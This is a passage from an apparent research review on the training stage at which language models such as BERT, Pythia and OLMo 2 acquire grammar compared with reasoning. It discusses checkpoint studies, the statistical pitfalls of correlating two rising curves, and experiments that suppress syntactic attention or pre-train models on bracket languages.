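GPT-2 began to learn the constructions one after another. It began to distinguish verbs that need an object from verbs that don't before step 100, and the verb classes after step 100. Relative clauses came later. "The person that Optimus spoke with" needs no noun after "with", but "The person thinks that Optimus spoke with" does. The model began to treat these differently at around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give", so its knowledge of relative clauses generalized within a verb class before it generalized across classes. Jian and Manning date each onset to the step where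 the divergence rises at least 0.01 above its average for the first 30 steps and stays there. This rule detects the first lasting change in the predictions, when many of them may still be wrong, so these dates should be earlier than dates based on accuracy.

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, looked inside the models instead. For each BLiMP pair they subtracted the model's averaged vector for the bad sentence from its vector for the good one, after scaling both to the same length. Their index for a phenomenon, such as agreement, is

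average cosine similarity within the phenomenon − average cosine similarity with other phenomena

In their own GPT-2 models, the index stayed near zero for the first 2 million tokens and then rose gradually. Increases in the index were modestly associated with increases in BLiMP accuracy (a standardised slope of about 0.15). Two kinds of trained probe showed no significant improvement between the untrained model and the final one, which is another reason not to rely on probes alone to date when grammar appears. But the index could also rise when a model has not learned agreement in general. Agreement pairs tend to involve the same few word endings, so their difference vectors could become alike once the model represents those endings consistently.

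The paper also describes a "critical period" that ends after about 16 million tokens, when copies with different random seeds are supposed to converge. But in its own statistics, the normalised difference between two copies averaged −0.02 in the early phase and 0.19 in the late phase, which looks more like divergence. The runs ended at about 2 billion tokens, when larger models' grammar scores are usually still rising. The gradual increase in the index is therefore more convincing than any particular date for when it finished.

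### OLMo 2 and Pythia

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier tracked grammar and reasoning together in OLMo 2 7B, although their main question was about the brain. A language model's internal vectors can help predict brain scans of people listening to a story. As the model trains, the predictions become better for the left hemisphere, which is dominant for language, than for the right. They asked which of the model's abilities develops at the same time as this asymmetry, using scans of 49 English speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince*.

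Accuracy on BLiMP and Zorro rose in the same stretch of training as the asymmetry, at around 10 billion tokens, or a quarter of one percent of the run. The researchers also had each checkpoint continue ten short prompts, five times each, and used another model to rate the grammar. The ratings rose between 5 and 13 billion tokens. One continuation of "Are you" contains "The way with the way you a" after 1 billion tokens, while the continuation after 30 billion begins "Are you using the new Google Mail?"

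For comparison they used four standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choose the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 25% |
| ARC | answer school science questions | about 25% |
| WinoGrande | decide which noun a pronoun refers to | 50% |
| GSM8K | write the answer to a school maths problem | near 0% |

All four followed different schedules from grammar and kept improving after grammar's main rise. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier conclude that the model acquires this kind of competence later, but they plot the fitted midpoints without giving the values, so the delay is hard to quantify. Two further tests, on brackets and arithmetic, used pairs of strings, as BLiMP does. The model learned the bracket test well before grammar. The arithmetic test used pairs such as "36 × 41 = 1476" and "36 × 41 = 1486", and its curve also differed from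 the one for grammar. Because these tests share BLiMP's format but follow different curves, they help rule out the possibility that the rise at 10 billion tokens was just the model getting better at comparing pairs.

The researchers repeated part of this with Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, using ten checkpoints from about 30 million to 300 billion tokens. The brain asymmetry again rose with BLiMP and Zorro scores, but not with arithmetic or bracket scores. They didn't run the four benchmarks on Pythia, so this replication is better evidence for the link between grammar and the brain asymmetry than for the order in which grammar and reasoning appear.

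They also tested OLMo 2 in French and Chinese, with scans of 28 French and 35 Chinese speakers. In each language they compared a grammar test with a broader one, which was a version of HellaSwag in French and a collection of exam questions in Chinese. In both languages, the asymmetry followed the grammar test more closely than the broader one. The model learned grammar later and more slowly than in English, as they expected given that it was trained mostly on English. A date like 10 billion tokens therefore reflects the mix of training text as much as it reflects grammar.

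Matsuda and Asahara study the same model in more detail in *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*. At 24 checkpoints, they trained a small set of add-on weights to write out dependency trees in 33 languages. The model could reliably produce output in the right format by step 1,000 to 2,000, or about 4 to 8 billion tokens. Some relations came late and fluctuated, especially indirect objects and clauses that act as subjects. Part of that is probably noise, since the English test set has only 25 such clauses and a single error changes the score by 4 points. The add-on weights also learn from several hundred thousand words of parsed text, so these results show how easily a checkpoint can learn to parse rather than how much grammar it already uses.

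The best evidence on Pythia comes from AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*. They tested 34 checkpoints of eight models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, spanning about 300 billion tokens of training. They measured formal competence with BLiMP and SyntaxGym, a set of 31 grammar tests, and functional competence with HellaSwag, WinoGrande, the easy and hard halves of ARC, and two tests of social and physical common sense. They rescaled every score so that random guessing scores zero.

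Formal competence levelled off at around 4 billion tokens. Functional competence emerged later and kept growing long afterwards. In Pythia, 4 billion tokens is roughly step 1,900 of 143,000, whereas the transformations that Michelle Chen et al. plotted for Pythia-410M didn't form clear clusters until between steps 16,000 and 64,000. The graphs in *From Language to Cognition* have an axis that is logarithmic up to 16 billion tokens and linear after that, so a curve can appear to bend at that point just because the scale changes.

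AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that Pythia models scored above chance on the grammar tests before any training, though not on the functional tests. One possible reason is that an untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so the sentence with fewer tokens tends to get a higher total probability, and in some test sets that sentence may often be the grammatical one. A threshold only slightly above 50% could put the onset of grammar at step 0.

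The dates from different models are closer than they first appear. Angelica Chen et al. trained BERT on 256 texts of 512 tokens at each step, so 20,000 to 30,000 steps is about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens:

| Study | Model | What happened | Tokens | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelica Chen et al. | BERT | steep drop in loss, with jumps in attention structure and BLiMP | 2.6–3.9 billion | 2–3% of a planned million steps |
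| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Pythia | grammar scores levelled off | about 4 billion | 1.3% |
| Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier | OLMo 2 7B | grammar scores rose | about 10 billion | 0.25% |

Estimates of when models learn grammar differ about tenfold as a share of training, mostly because the runs differ so much in length, but only three- or fourfold in number of tokens. Twenty percent of OLMo 2's training would be almost 800 billion tokens, so "the first 20%" does not usefully describe when modern models learn grammar. Estimates differ even within the Pythia family. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier consider 10 billion tokens a good estimate for Pythia too, while AlKhamissi and colleagues report that its grammar scores level off well before that.

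A factor of two or three in these dates hardly affects the order, because success on harder tests can come much later, as it did on false-belief tasks for OLMo 2. But the dates are for broad tests that allow many shortcuts, such as BLiMP, and the model may learn some of the structure that interests linguists considerably later.

### The order of 91 simple tasks

A model could also learn abilities in an order that reflects how they build on one another. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis and tests it with 91 tasks. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple tasks. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines putting a verb in its "-ing" form with capitalizing every letter.

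One study dated each task by the first checkpoint at which a model exceeded 80% accuracy on it, then ranked the tasks by date for each model. The models came from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 projects and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged .81 and ranged from .64 to .93, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came near the end.

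This agreement depends on the onset rule:

| Rule | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | .86 | .60 | .96 |
| 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row | .79 | .60 | .96 |
| 50% of the model's best score | .53 | .09 | .87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | .50 | .08 | .77 |

Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds are at fault, since a weak model can reach 80% of its low best score and still be unable to do the task. That is reasonable, but fixed thresholds may also exaggerate the agreement. Tasks that a model never learns are grouped together at the end of its ranking, so two models that fail the same hard tasks have rankings that agree on those tasks, even though neither ranking shows when the models would learn them. The high correlation may therefore partly show that the same tasks are difficult for different models.

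Several of the tests are also very short. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false items, so passing takes 10 correct answers. A model that guessed would pass about 2% of the time. If it guessed afresh at each of 20 checkpoints, it would have almost a one in three chance of passing at least once. Requiring three passes in a row should remove most of these false onsets, and the average correlation under that rule is still .79.

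Combined tasks appeared no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combination came before one of its parts, and in 3 it came before both. The 54 cases are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. If a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the combination right about 72% of the time. It then passes the 80% threshold on both parts but not on the combination, so the combination will appear later whether or not the model learned it from the parts. Some of the 22 exceptions may be noise, but they could also mean that a model can learn a combination directly.

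The study doesn't settle whether grammar precedes reasoning, because few of its tasks test syntax and its checkpoints are too far apart. One task, with 15 items, is to identify a word's part of speech. Others involve plurals, "-ing" forms and pronouns, but none resembles a BLiMP test of agreement across a relative clause. The researchers took about 20 checkpoints per model, at least 15 billion tokens apart on average, so OLMo 2's grammar could have gone from poor to good between two of them.

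### What counts as complex reasoning

Most of the reasoning tested in these comparisons is fairly simple. HellaSwag items require predicting what is likely to happen next in an everyday scene, and many ARC questions mainly require knowing a scientific fact. Researchers also classify similar items differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues count WinoGrande items like "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" as common-sense reasoning, while Liu, Sun and colleagues put nearly the same sentence under reading comprehension. Such items can still help separate grammar from reasoning. Changing "large" to "small" changes what "it" refers to from the trophy to the suitcase but leaves the grammar the same, so grammar alone can't solve both versions.

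Harder tests bring a different problem, because small models can't do them. AlKhamissi and colleagues left the three smallest Pythia models out of their analysis of functional competence because they scored at chance on many of the tests. Liu, Sun and colleagues excluded every model with fewer than 410 million weights because they performed poorly. The smallest model that either group kept was therefore Pythia-410M, in which Michelle Chen et al. measured embedding distance.

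When a model scores near chance, small changes in its score mean very little. On 1,000 four-choice questions, guessing gives 25% on average, but the score will fall between about 22% and 28% in 95% of cases. A rise from 25% to 27% over the course of training could easily be luck, and a researcher could still correlate that rise with a measure of grammar.

GSM8K is closer to what most people mean by complex reasoning because its problems take several steps, but this makes it harder to interpret when the ability appears. A model gets credit only for the right final answer. If a problem requires five correct steps, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve it about 3% of the time. At 80% per step, the success rate is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. Steady improvement in single steps would therefore look like an ability that was missing for most of training and then arrived quickly.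 Liu, Sun and colleagues point out that failure on GSM8K can also have several causes, since a model may be unable to do arithmetic, plan or understand the question.

A study of checkpoints should probably use a range of reasoning tests, from single-step problems to ones that combine several steps. Researchers should include only tests on which the model ends up clearly above chance. They should also record the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which can show improvement before accuracy does. They should use the same rule to date the onset of grammar and reasoning, then check whether a different rule gives the same order.

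Even a careful study of this kind would cover only the beginnings of reasoning, because the strongest models of 2026 owe much of their reasoning to post-training, the further training on problems, instructions and feedback that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Mahowald and colleagues had observed that functional tasks often need specialised fine-tuning, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) attributes the marked improvement in recent models' reasoning to intensive post-training. The developers of those models don't publish checkpoints from that stage, so outside researchers can't track grammar and reasoning through it. If those models resemble OLMo 2, their scores on tests like BLiMP would have been nearly flat since early in the first stage of training, leaving very little growth in grammar to compare with the growth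 in reasoning.

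## Testing whether the two curves are related

Michelle Chen et al. compared structure with reasoning in Pythia-410M, a much smaller model than OLMo 2. They used checkpoints from step 0, step 1,000, each doubling up to step 64,000, and steps 96,000, 128,000 and 143,000, where training ends. At each checkpoint, they measured the average embedding distance for their transformations and compared it with perplexity and benchmark accuracy. They measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on two parts of the Paloma benchmark, WikiText-103 again and the Penn Treebank. They measured accuracy on tests from the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used package of benchmarks. They describe these as tests of reasoning and knowledge, including causal and physical reasoning.

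The average distance grew during training and rose sharply around step 64,000. Michelle Chen et al. interpret this as a phase transition, after which the model distinguishes structures more clearly.

### Conflicting descriptions of one result

They describe the comparison in four places, and the descriptions don't agree:

| Part of the paper | Distance and perplexity | Distance and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
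| Abstract | not mentioned | structure correlates with complex reasoning |
| Detailed results | distance goes more closely with gains in language modelling | the model improved little on causal and physical reasoning |
| Summary of the results | no close correlation | structure correlates with the more complex reasoning tasks |
| Appendix | lower perplexity goes with larger distances | distances rise late, "paralleling performance gains" |

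The text gives no correlation coefficient for either relationship, so readers can't check which description fits best. Michelle Chen et al. kept the claim about reasoning in their abstract when the paper appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

The appendix and the summary may disagree about perplexity because they use "correlate" in different senses, and both could be right. Perplexity fell sharply early in training, while the distance rose most sharply late. If neither curve ever reversed, each checkpoint would have a lower perplexity and a larger distance than the one before, which is a perfect negative rank correlation. The ordinary linear correlation would be weaker, because a plot of one against the other would be far from a straight line. Perplexity may also have risen near the end, since Godey and colleagues found that the loss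 of Pythia models with up to 410 million weights, measured on text from the models' own training data, rose again late in training.

The statements about reasoning are harder to reconcile. If the model hardly improved at reasoning, there was hardly any improvement for structure to go with. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the model family, lists scores for Pythia-410M at two late checkpoints:

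| Test | Task | Guessing | Step 93,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | predict the last word of a passage | near 0% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| SciQ | answer science questions | 25% | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| PIQA | choose the sensible way to do a physical task | 50% | 66.7% | 66.8% |
| ARC, easy half | answer school science questions | about 25% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| ARC, hard half | the same, with harder questions | about 25% | 21.8% | 21.3% |
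| WinoGrande | decide what a pronoun refers to | 50% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| WSC | the same, with older and fewer items | 50% | 62.5% | 56.7% |
| LogiQA | answer logic questions from exams | 25% | 20.6% | 22.0% |

The standard errors are between 0.7 and 1.6 points, except on WSC, where they are almost 5. All of the changes could plausibly be sampling error.

Both checkpoints come after step 64,000, so the table can't rule out a jump in reasoning at that point. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested models on the same eight benchmarks from the start of training, about every 10,000 steps for most of the run. They trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest Pythia models, including the one with 410 million weights. On WinoGrande, WSC, LogiQA and the hard half of ARC, all the models did about as well as guessing. *Pythia* also reports that models with fewer than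 a billion weights did poorly on simple addition even late in training, with 16 worked examples in the prompt.

Michelle Chen et al. may have used other tests from the same package, and Pythia-410M learned to answer some easier questions. But judging by these benchmarks, it never acquired much complex reasoning that could have developed alongside syntactic structure.

### The rise at step 64,000

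At each step, a Pythia model trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Step 64,000 therefore comes after 134 billion tokens, 45% of the way through training. In OLMo 2, accuracy on minimal pairs rose at around 10 billion tokens, which would be about step 4,800 in Pythia.

Model size doesn't seem to explain the gap. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that simple abilities, including subject-verb agreement, tend to develop after the same number of tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. In the copies that van der Wal and colleagues studied, accuracy on BLiMP's gender agreement pairs began to rise between steps 100 and 1,000. Probe scores for parts of speech and dependencies began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000, or 21 billion tokens, so by step 64,000 the scores had been fairly stable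 for over 100 billion tokens.

The date of the rise is imprecise because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 32,000 and 96,000 (67 and 201 billion tokens). The spacing could also make the rise look more sudden than it was, since even steady growth looks like a late jump on a logarithmic axis. Pythia has a public checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, so anyone could date the rise much more precisely.

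If the rise is real, it may have little to do with syntax. Embedding distance grows when a model's vectors get longer, which hardly affects the model's predictions. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that the ratio of largest to median activation in Pythia's last layers began to decline after about 60,000 steps, around the time of the rise. Growth in typical activations would lower this ratio and push all sentences further apart. However, the ratio would also decline if the largest activations shrank, which wouldn't explain the rise, so this explanation still needs testing.

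Another possibility is a change in how the vectors are spread out. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective number of dimensions that a model's last-layer vectors occupy:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies in direction i. Two directions with equal shares give 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. In both Pythia and OLMo 2, this number dropped at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, then dropped again as variance became concentrated in the strongest directions. The loss decreased almost steadily throughout. Such changes in the spread of variance could alter the distance between any two sentences, whether or not their syntax differs.

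Li and colleagues also found that most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came in the last of these phases. If embedding distance rose in the same phase, it would correlate with better performance even if syntax had no special role in the improvement. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

One of their experiments gives a further reason to distrust raw distances. When they removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B's vectors, accuracy on SciQ rose from 84% to 85%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 23%, no better than guessing. The directions in which vectors vary most tend to dominate embedding distance, so the distance may largely reflect directions that the model doesn't need, at least for science questions.

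A more favourable explanation is that the model was learning something about language that BLiMP doesn't test. *CxMP* (2026) uses minimal pairs to test whether a model understands what grammatical constructions mean. OLMo 2 could handle roughly 80% of BLiMP's phenomena by around 50 billion tokens and gained only a point or two afterwards, but its scores on the new pairs kept improving until the end of training. Transformation pairs also involve the relation between form and meaning, so a measure based on them could well keep rising after a model has learned agreement. But the improvement on CxMP was gradual, so it doesn't explain a sharp rise.

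The probes give some evidence against a sudden reorganisation of syntax. van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between probes trained on successive checkpoints, which shows how much the direction encoding a property has shifted. The angles kept shrinking from about step 10,000. Longer vectors would leave these angles unchanged, so the result is compatible with distance increasing only because the vectors grew longer.

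The simplest check would be to measure the distance between unrelated sentences at the same checkpoints. If that distance also rose around step 64,000, the rise would not be specific to transformations.

### Why rising curves correlate

Even with a perfect measure of structure and a model that could reason, a correlation between the two curves would be weak evidence. Consider some invented scores from eight checkpoints:

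| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Reasoning accuracy (%) | 25 | 29 | 31 | 32 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 41 |

The usual correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two series. A checkpoint adds to r if both scores are above average or both are below. When two curves rise, both are mostly below average early on and above it later, so r is positive whatever made them rise. Here it is 0.89, which looks impressive. But the checkpoint's number, from 1 to 8, correlates with accuracy at 0.99, and nobody would conclude that reasoning depends on the numbering.

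Real training curves behave the same way. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how probe scores developed in Pythia models of different sizes and found an average correlation of 0.99. The models were trained separately, so none could have influenced another. Their curves match because they learned from similar data by the same procedure, and because the same tasks were easy or hard for all of them.

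A better comparison uses the changes from one checkpoint to the next:

| Interval | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in structure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Change in accuracy | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Now r is −0.45. Accuracy rose most when structure barely changed, and the largest gain in structure came with one of the smallest gains in accuracy. This shows that the 0.89 came from the shared upward trend. The negative correlation doesn't show that structure harms reasoning, because with only seven intervals a correlation has to reach about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant.

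Comparing changes makes noise more prominent, since each change contains the errors of two measurements, and it can miss a delayed effect. If structure learned in one interval helped reasoning only in the next, the changes would have to be compared one interval apart. With the invented scores, that comparison gives r = 0.40. A researcher who chose the delay after seeing the data could therefore report either a negative or a positive relationship.

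The finding of Michelle Chen et al. still has value. If reasoning depends on structure, the two should normally rise together, and a model whose reasoning improved while its structure declined would have been a serious problem for the idea. Their hypothesis passed that test, at least as they summarise the results, and they say only that reasoning "may require" structural information. The late rise also partly helps their case, because structural knowledge that keeps growing could track reasoning that develops over hundreds of billions of tokens, while knowledge that is complete by 10 billion could not.

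A shared rise is weak evidence that reasoning depends on syntactic structure, because it is almost as likely if reasoning doesn't. Suppose the probability of a shared rise is 95% if reasoning depends on structure and 90% if it doesn't. Someone who gave dependence a 50% chance should then raise that to about 51%. Stronger evidence would be a result we would expect if reasoning depends on structure, but not if the model is only improving in general.

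### What a stronger test would need

Researchers can remove the shared trend by comparing several copies of the same model at the same step, when all of them have trained on the same number of tokens. They can then test whether the copies with more structure also reason better. For this comparison, the runs of van der Wal and colleagues and the original models together provide ten copies of each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per copy. The copies differ in their random starting weights and in how the training text is divided into batches.

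This comparison is limited because, with only ten copies, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be significant. The copies also mostly perform alike, so there is little variation to explain. Two of the 410M runs had spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. If structure scores also dropped in those runs, the two runs alone could produce a strong correlation, because a damaged model tends to get worse at everything. Researchers should report the result with and without these runs.

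Researchers can give larger models harder reasoning tests, but repeating their training runs takes a lot of computing time. *Pythia* reports that one run took 2,540 A100 GPU-hours for the 410M model and 72,300 for the 12B model. For larger models, researchers mostly have to compare single runs from different families. Liu, Sun and colleagues list several model families with public checkpoints, including OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion.

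Adding model families doesn't help much if they all develop in the same way, because ten models with the same trends would just repeat the same misleading correlation ten times. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen) reports that this is largely true of the behaviour it studied. The useful comparisons are between models that ought to differ. Amber and Crystal, two 7B models from the LLM360 project, are promising because Amber was trained mainly on natural language and Crystal's data has much more code. If Crystal reasoned earlier than Amber, the dependence hypothesis would predict that it also acquired the relevant structure earlier.

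Grammar and reasoning might also develop separately during post-training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses six intermediate checkpoints from the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B and checkpoints from three successive stages of OLMo 3's training. If reasoning improved a lot during these stages while grammatical structure did not grow, the improvement would not have required further growth in structure, though it might still have depended on the structure already there.

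Researchers also need to separate structure from general progress. One way is a regression across many models and checkpoints:

reasoning = β₀ + β₁ · structure + β₂ · loss + β₃ · log(tokens) + error

The coefficient β₁ shows whether models with more structure reason better than other models with the same loss and the same amount of training. It is hard to estimate from a single run because loss and tokens change together so closely. Including models of different sizes helps, since a small model late in training can have the same loss as a larger one much earlier. A low β₁ would still not rule out an effect, because better grammar lowers the loss, and controlling for loss could therefore remove part of a real effect.

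Placebo measures would also be useful. These are quantities that change during training but shouldn't matter for reasoning in the way structure supposedly does. Examples include the average length of the vectors, the distance between unrelated sentences, and the distance produced by edits that change words but not structure. If they predict reasoning as well as the structural measure does, the structural measure adds nothing. The brain study by Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used arithmetic and bracket tests for a similar purpose.

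With ten transformations, eight benchmarks and three possible delays, researchers could calculate 240 correlations, of which about 12 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. They should therefore fix their prediction before anyone looks at the scores. For example, they could predict that among the ten 410M copies, those with a higher standardised distance ratio at step 10,000 will score higher on the easy half of ARC at step 20,000, after controlling for loss at step 10,000. They would also have to state in advance how small a correlation would count against the hypothesis.

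A successful prediction of this kind would be far better evidence of a relationship than two rising curves, but it could also arise because some copies start from weights that let them learn everything sooner. Controlling for loss would remove only part of that advantage.

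## Changing what structure a model learns

Researchers can also deliberately change how much structure a model learns, instead of relying on chance differences between copies. They train the same design on the same text, but in some runs they add something that encourages or suppresses structure. They repeat each version with several random seeds. If the versions differ by more than runs of the same version do, the addition caused the difference. It may have changed other things besides structure, so these experiments need controls too.

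Another option is to remove parts of a trained model and see what fails. Angelica Chen et al. consider this weaker evidence. The model may fail only because its other parts came to depend on the missing one, even though a model trained without that part would have managed. Removing a part after training also can't show whether the model needed it to learn.

Their results show that observation alone can be misleading. Among BERT models that differed only in random seed, those with more syntactic attention structure were no better at predicting words. But suppressing this structure during training lowered grammar scores. These findings can both be true if every ordinary run develops enough of the structure that small differences don't matter.

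### Suppressing attention between grammatical neighbours

To control the structure, Angelica Chen et al. added a term to BERT's loss:

L = L_pred + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(i, j)

L_pred is the usual loss for predicting masked words. The sums run over every word i and every word j that depends on it, as identified by an automatic parser, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. "The teacher thanked the student" has four dependencies. If their largest attention weights are 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, the double sum is 2.6, and with λ = 0.001 it adds 0.0026 to the loss. Gradient descent can reduce this penalty by shifting attention away from grammatical neighbours. If λ is negative, the same term rewards attention between them.

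When the penalty stayed on throughout, neither the usual jump in attention structure nor the jump in BLiMP accuracy that follows it clearly appeared. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of sentence-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on each task:

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
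|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Angelica Chen et al. conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The drop from 74% to 67% supports a somewhat weaker claim, because the penalised models still did much better than guessing. They either represented some of the grammar in other ways or relied on the shortcuts that BLiMP allows.

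Rewarding the syntactic structure did not raise BLiMP accuracy, and it made the models much worse at everything else. More syntactic structure is therefore not always better, even for grammar. A model has a limited number of attention heads, and the reward probably used heads that were needed for other purposes.

When Angelica Chen et al. lifted the penalty on syntactic attention at 3,000 steps, the attention structure emerged sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. When they left the penalty on, the loss fell sharply at around 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop, so the models had apparently found a different way to improve. They suggest that this strategy normally competes with syntactic attention. Models ended up worse when the penalty was lifted during this early drop than at any other time. After much longer suppression, the jump in attention structure never came.

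The brief penalty helped only slightly. Only the difference in loss was statistically significant, and the researchers had picked the 3,000-step version because it had the lowest loss. The advantage also faded in longer runs.

None of these outcomes measures complex reasoning. The fall in GLUE scores under the constant penalty could partly reflect lost information about meaning, because grammatical neighbours tell a model about more than syntax. A model that attends less to "ugly" when it processes "nests" loses information about the nests as well as about the grammar. Penalising attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked would help separate the two effects. Repeating the experiment on a model large enough to solve multi-step problems would test much more directly whether reasoning requires syntactic structure.

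### Brackets before text

Instead of altering the loss, researchers can give a model structured data before it trains on any text. In pre-pretraining, a model with random weights first trains briefly on artificial strings, often for 500 steps, and the resulting weights become the starting point for ordinary training. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four artificial languages:

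| Language | Example | Nested? | Definable in C-RASP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | `((()))` | yes | yes |
| k-Dyck | `([{}])` | yes | no |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | `([{])}` | yes, but pairs may cross | yes |
| Copying | `123123` | no | no |

In k-Shuffle Dyck, each kind of bracket has to balance, but different kinds can cross. In `([{])}`, the square pair sits inside the round pair, while the curly pair opens inside both and closes after them. Some human languages also have crossing dependencies. Swiss German, for example, can put several nouns in a row, followed by their verbs in the same order.

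C-RASP is a formal language for writing programs that count symbols. For every rule that a C-RASP program can check, some transformer can check it too, and there is evidence that transformers can learn such rules and apply them to strings longer than those they trained on. Hu, Petty and colleagues predicted that the most useful artificial languages would be both hierarchical and definable in C-RASP. A model could then learn a general way of tracking dependencies from the brackets and apply it to the grammar of real sentences. This is the grammatical-prior account of pre-pretraining, where a prior is a tendency a model has before it trains on text.

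The first test used Pythia-160M, which trained on about 665 million tokens of web text after the artificial phase. k-Shuffle Dyck reduced the loss most, followed by k-Dyck, while no amount of copying reduced it. The ranking fits the prediction only partly, since k-Dyck isn't definable in C-RASP but did better than 1-Dyck, which meets both conditions. 1-Dyck also has only two symbols, compared with 128 for the others. All four languages, including copying, raised BLiMP accuracy.

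The experiment had good controls. Random strings raised the loss, and an extra 500 steps on ordinary text helped less than training on brackets. The researchers also made strings that matched k-Shuffle Dyck in the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but didn't follow its rule. These did worse than k-Shuffle Dyck itself. Too much bracket training was harmful, however, and the smallest amount of k-Shuffle Dyck they tried, about 30 million tokens, worked best.

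In a larger test with Pythia-1B, the model without brackets trained on 1.63 billion tokens. The model with brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion, including the brackets, which is a saving of

1 − 1.10 / 1.63 = 33%

Hu, Petty and colleagues also looked for signs that the model was reusing what it had learned from brackets. After that phase, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the full model on text and switched off the other half. The model had a lower loss and higher BLiMP accuracy with these heads than with a random half. Switching off the other heads reduced accuracy on word endings more than accuracy on syntax and meaning, which suggests that the remaining heads mostly handle structure.

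Mita and colleagues took the grammatical idea further in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*. Their generator, MP-STRUCT, builds sentence structures without words, using three operations from Chomsky's later work. Merge joins two units into a phrase, Agree matches a verb's number to its subject's, and Move puts a phrase at the front and leaves a marker where it came from. They also made a simpler version, MP-STRUCT Core, which places a distinctive symbol beside each bracket that takes part in a dependency. These symbols make a bracket's partner easier to find than in k-Shuffle Dyck, where a `)` that follows `([(` could belong to either round bracket.

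They used Pythia-1B with three seeds per version, and compared each one with a model that had no artificial phase:

| Artificial phase | Training steps saved | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.8% |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 29% | 76.4% |
| MP-STRUCT | 29% | 75.5% |
| MP-STRUCT Core | 31% | 76.4% |

The savings varied by 6 or 7 points between seeds, so the lead of MP-STRUCT Core over k-Shuffle Dyck may be chance. The result still counts against part of the earlier prediction, because MP-STRUCT Core isn't definable in C-RASP. The BLiMP scores are harder to reconcile with the grammatical account. The gains of 0.6 points were statistically significant but tiny, and the language that imitates grammar in the most detail gave no gain. Mita and colleagues conclude that MP-STRUCT mainly speeds up learning and does little to improve the model's final grammar.

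Their best evidence for a language-like bias came from text with the words reversed. A model trained first on k-Shuffle Dyck learned reversed text about as easily as normal text, but one trained first on MP-STRUCT learned it less easily, probably because Move always shifts phrases in the same direction. A preference for one direction is a real property of language, but it is much less than knowing the rules of English.

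### The same idea in larger models

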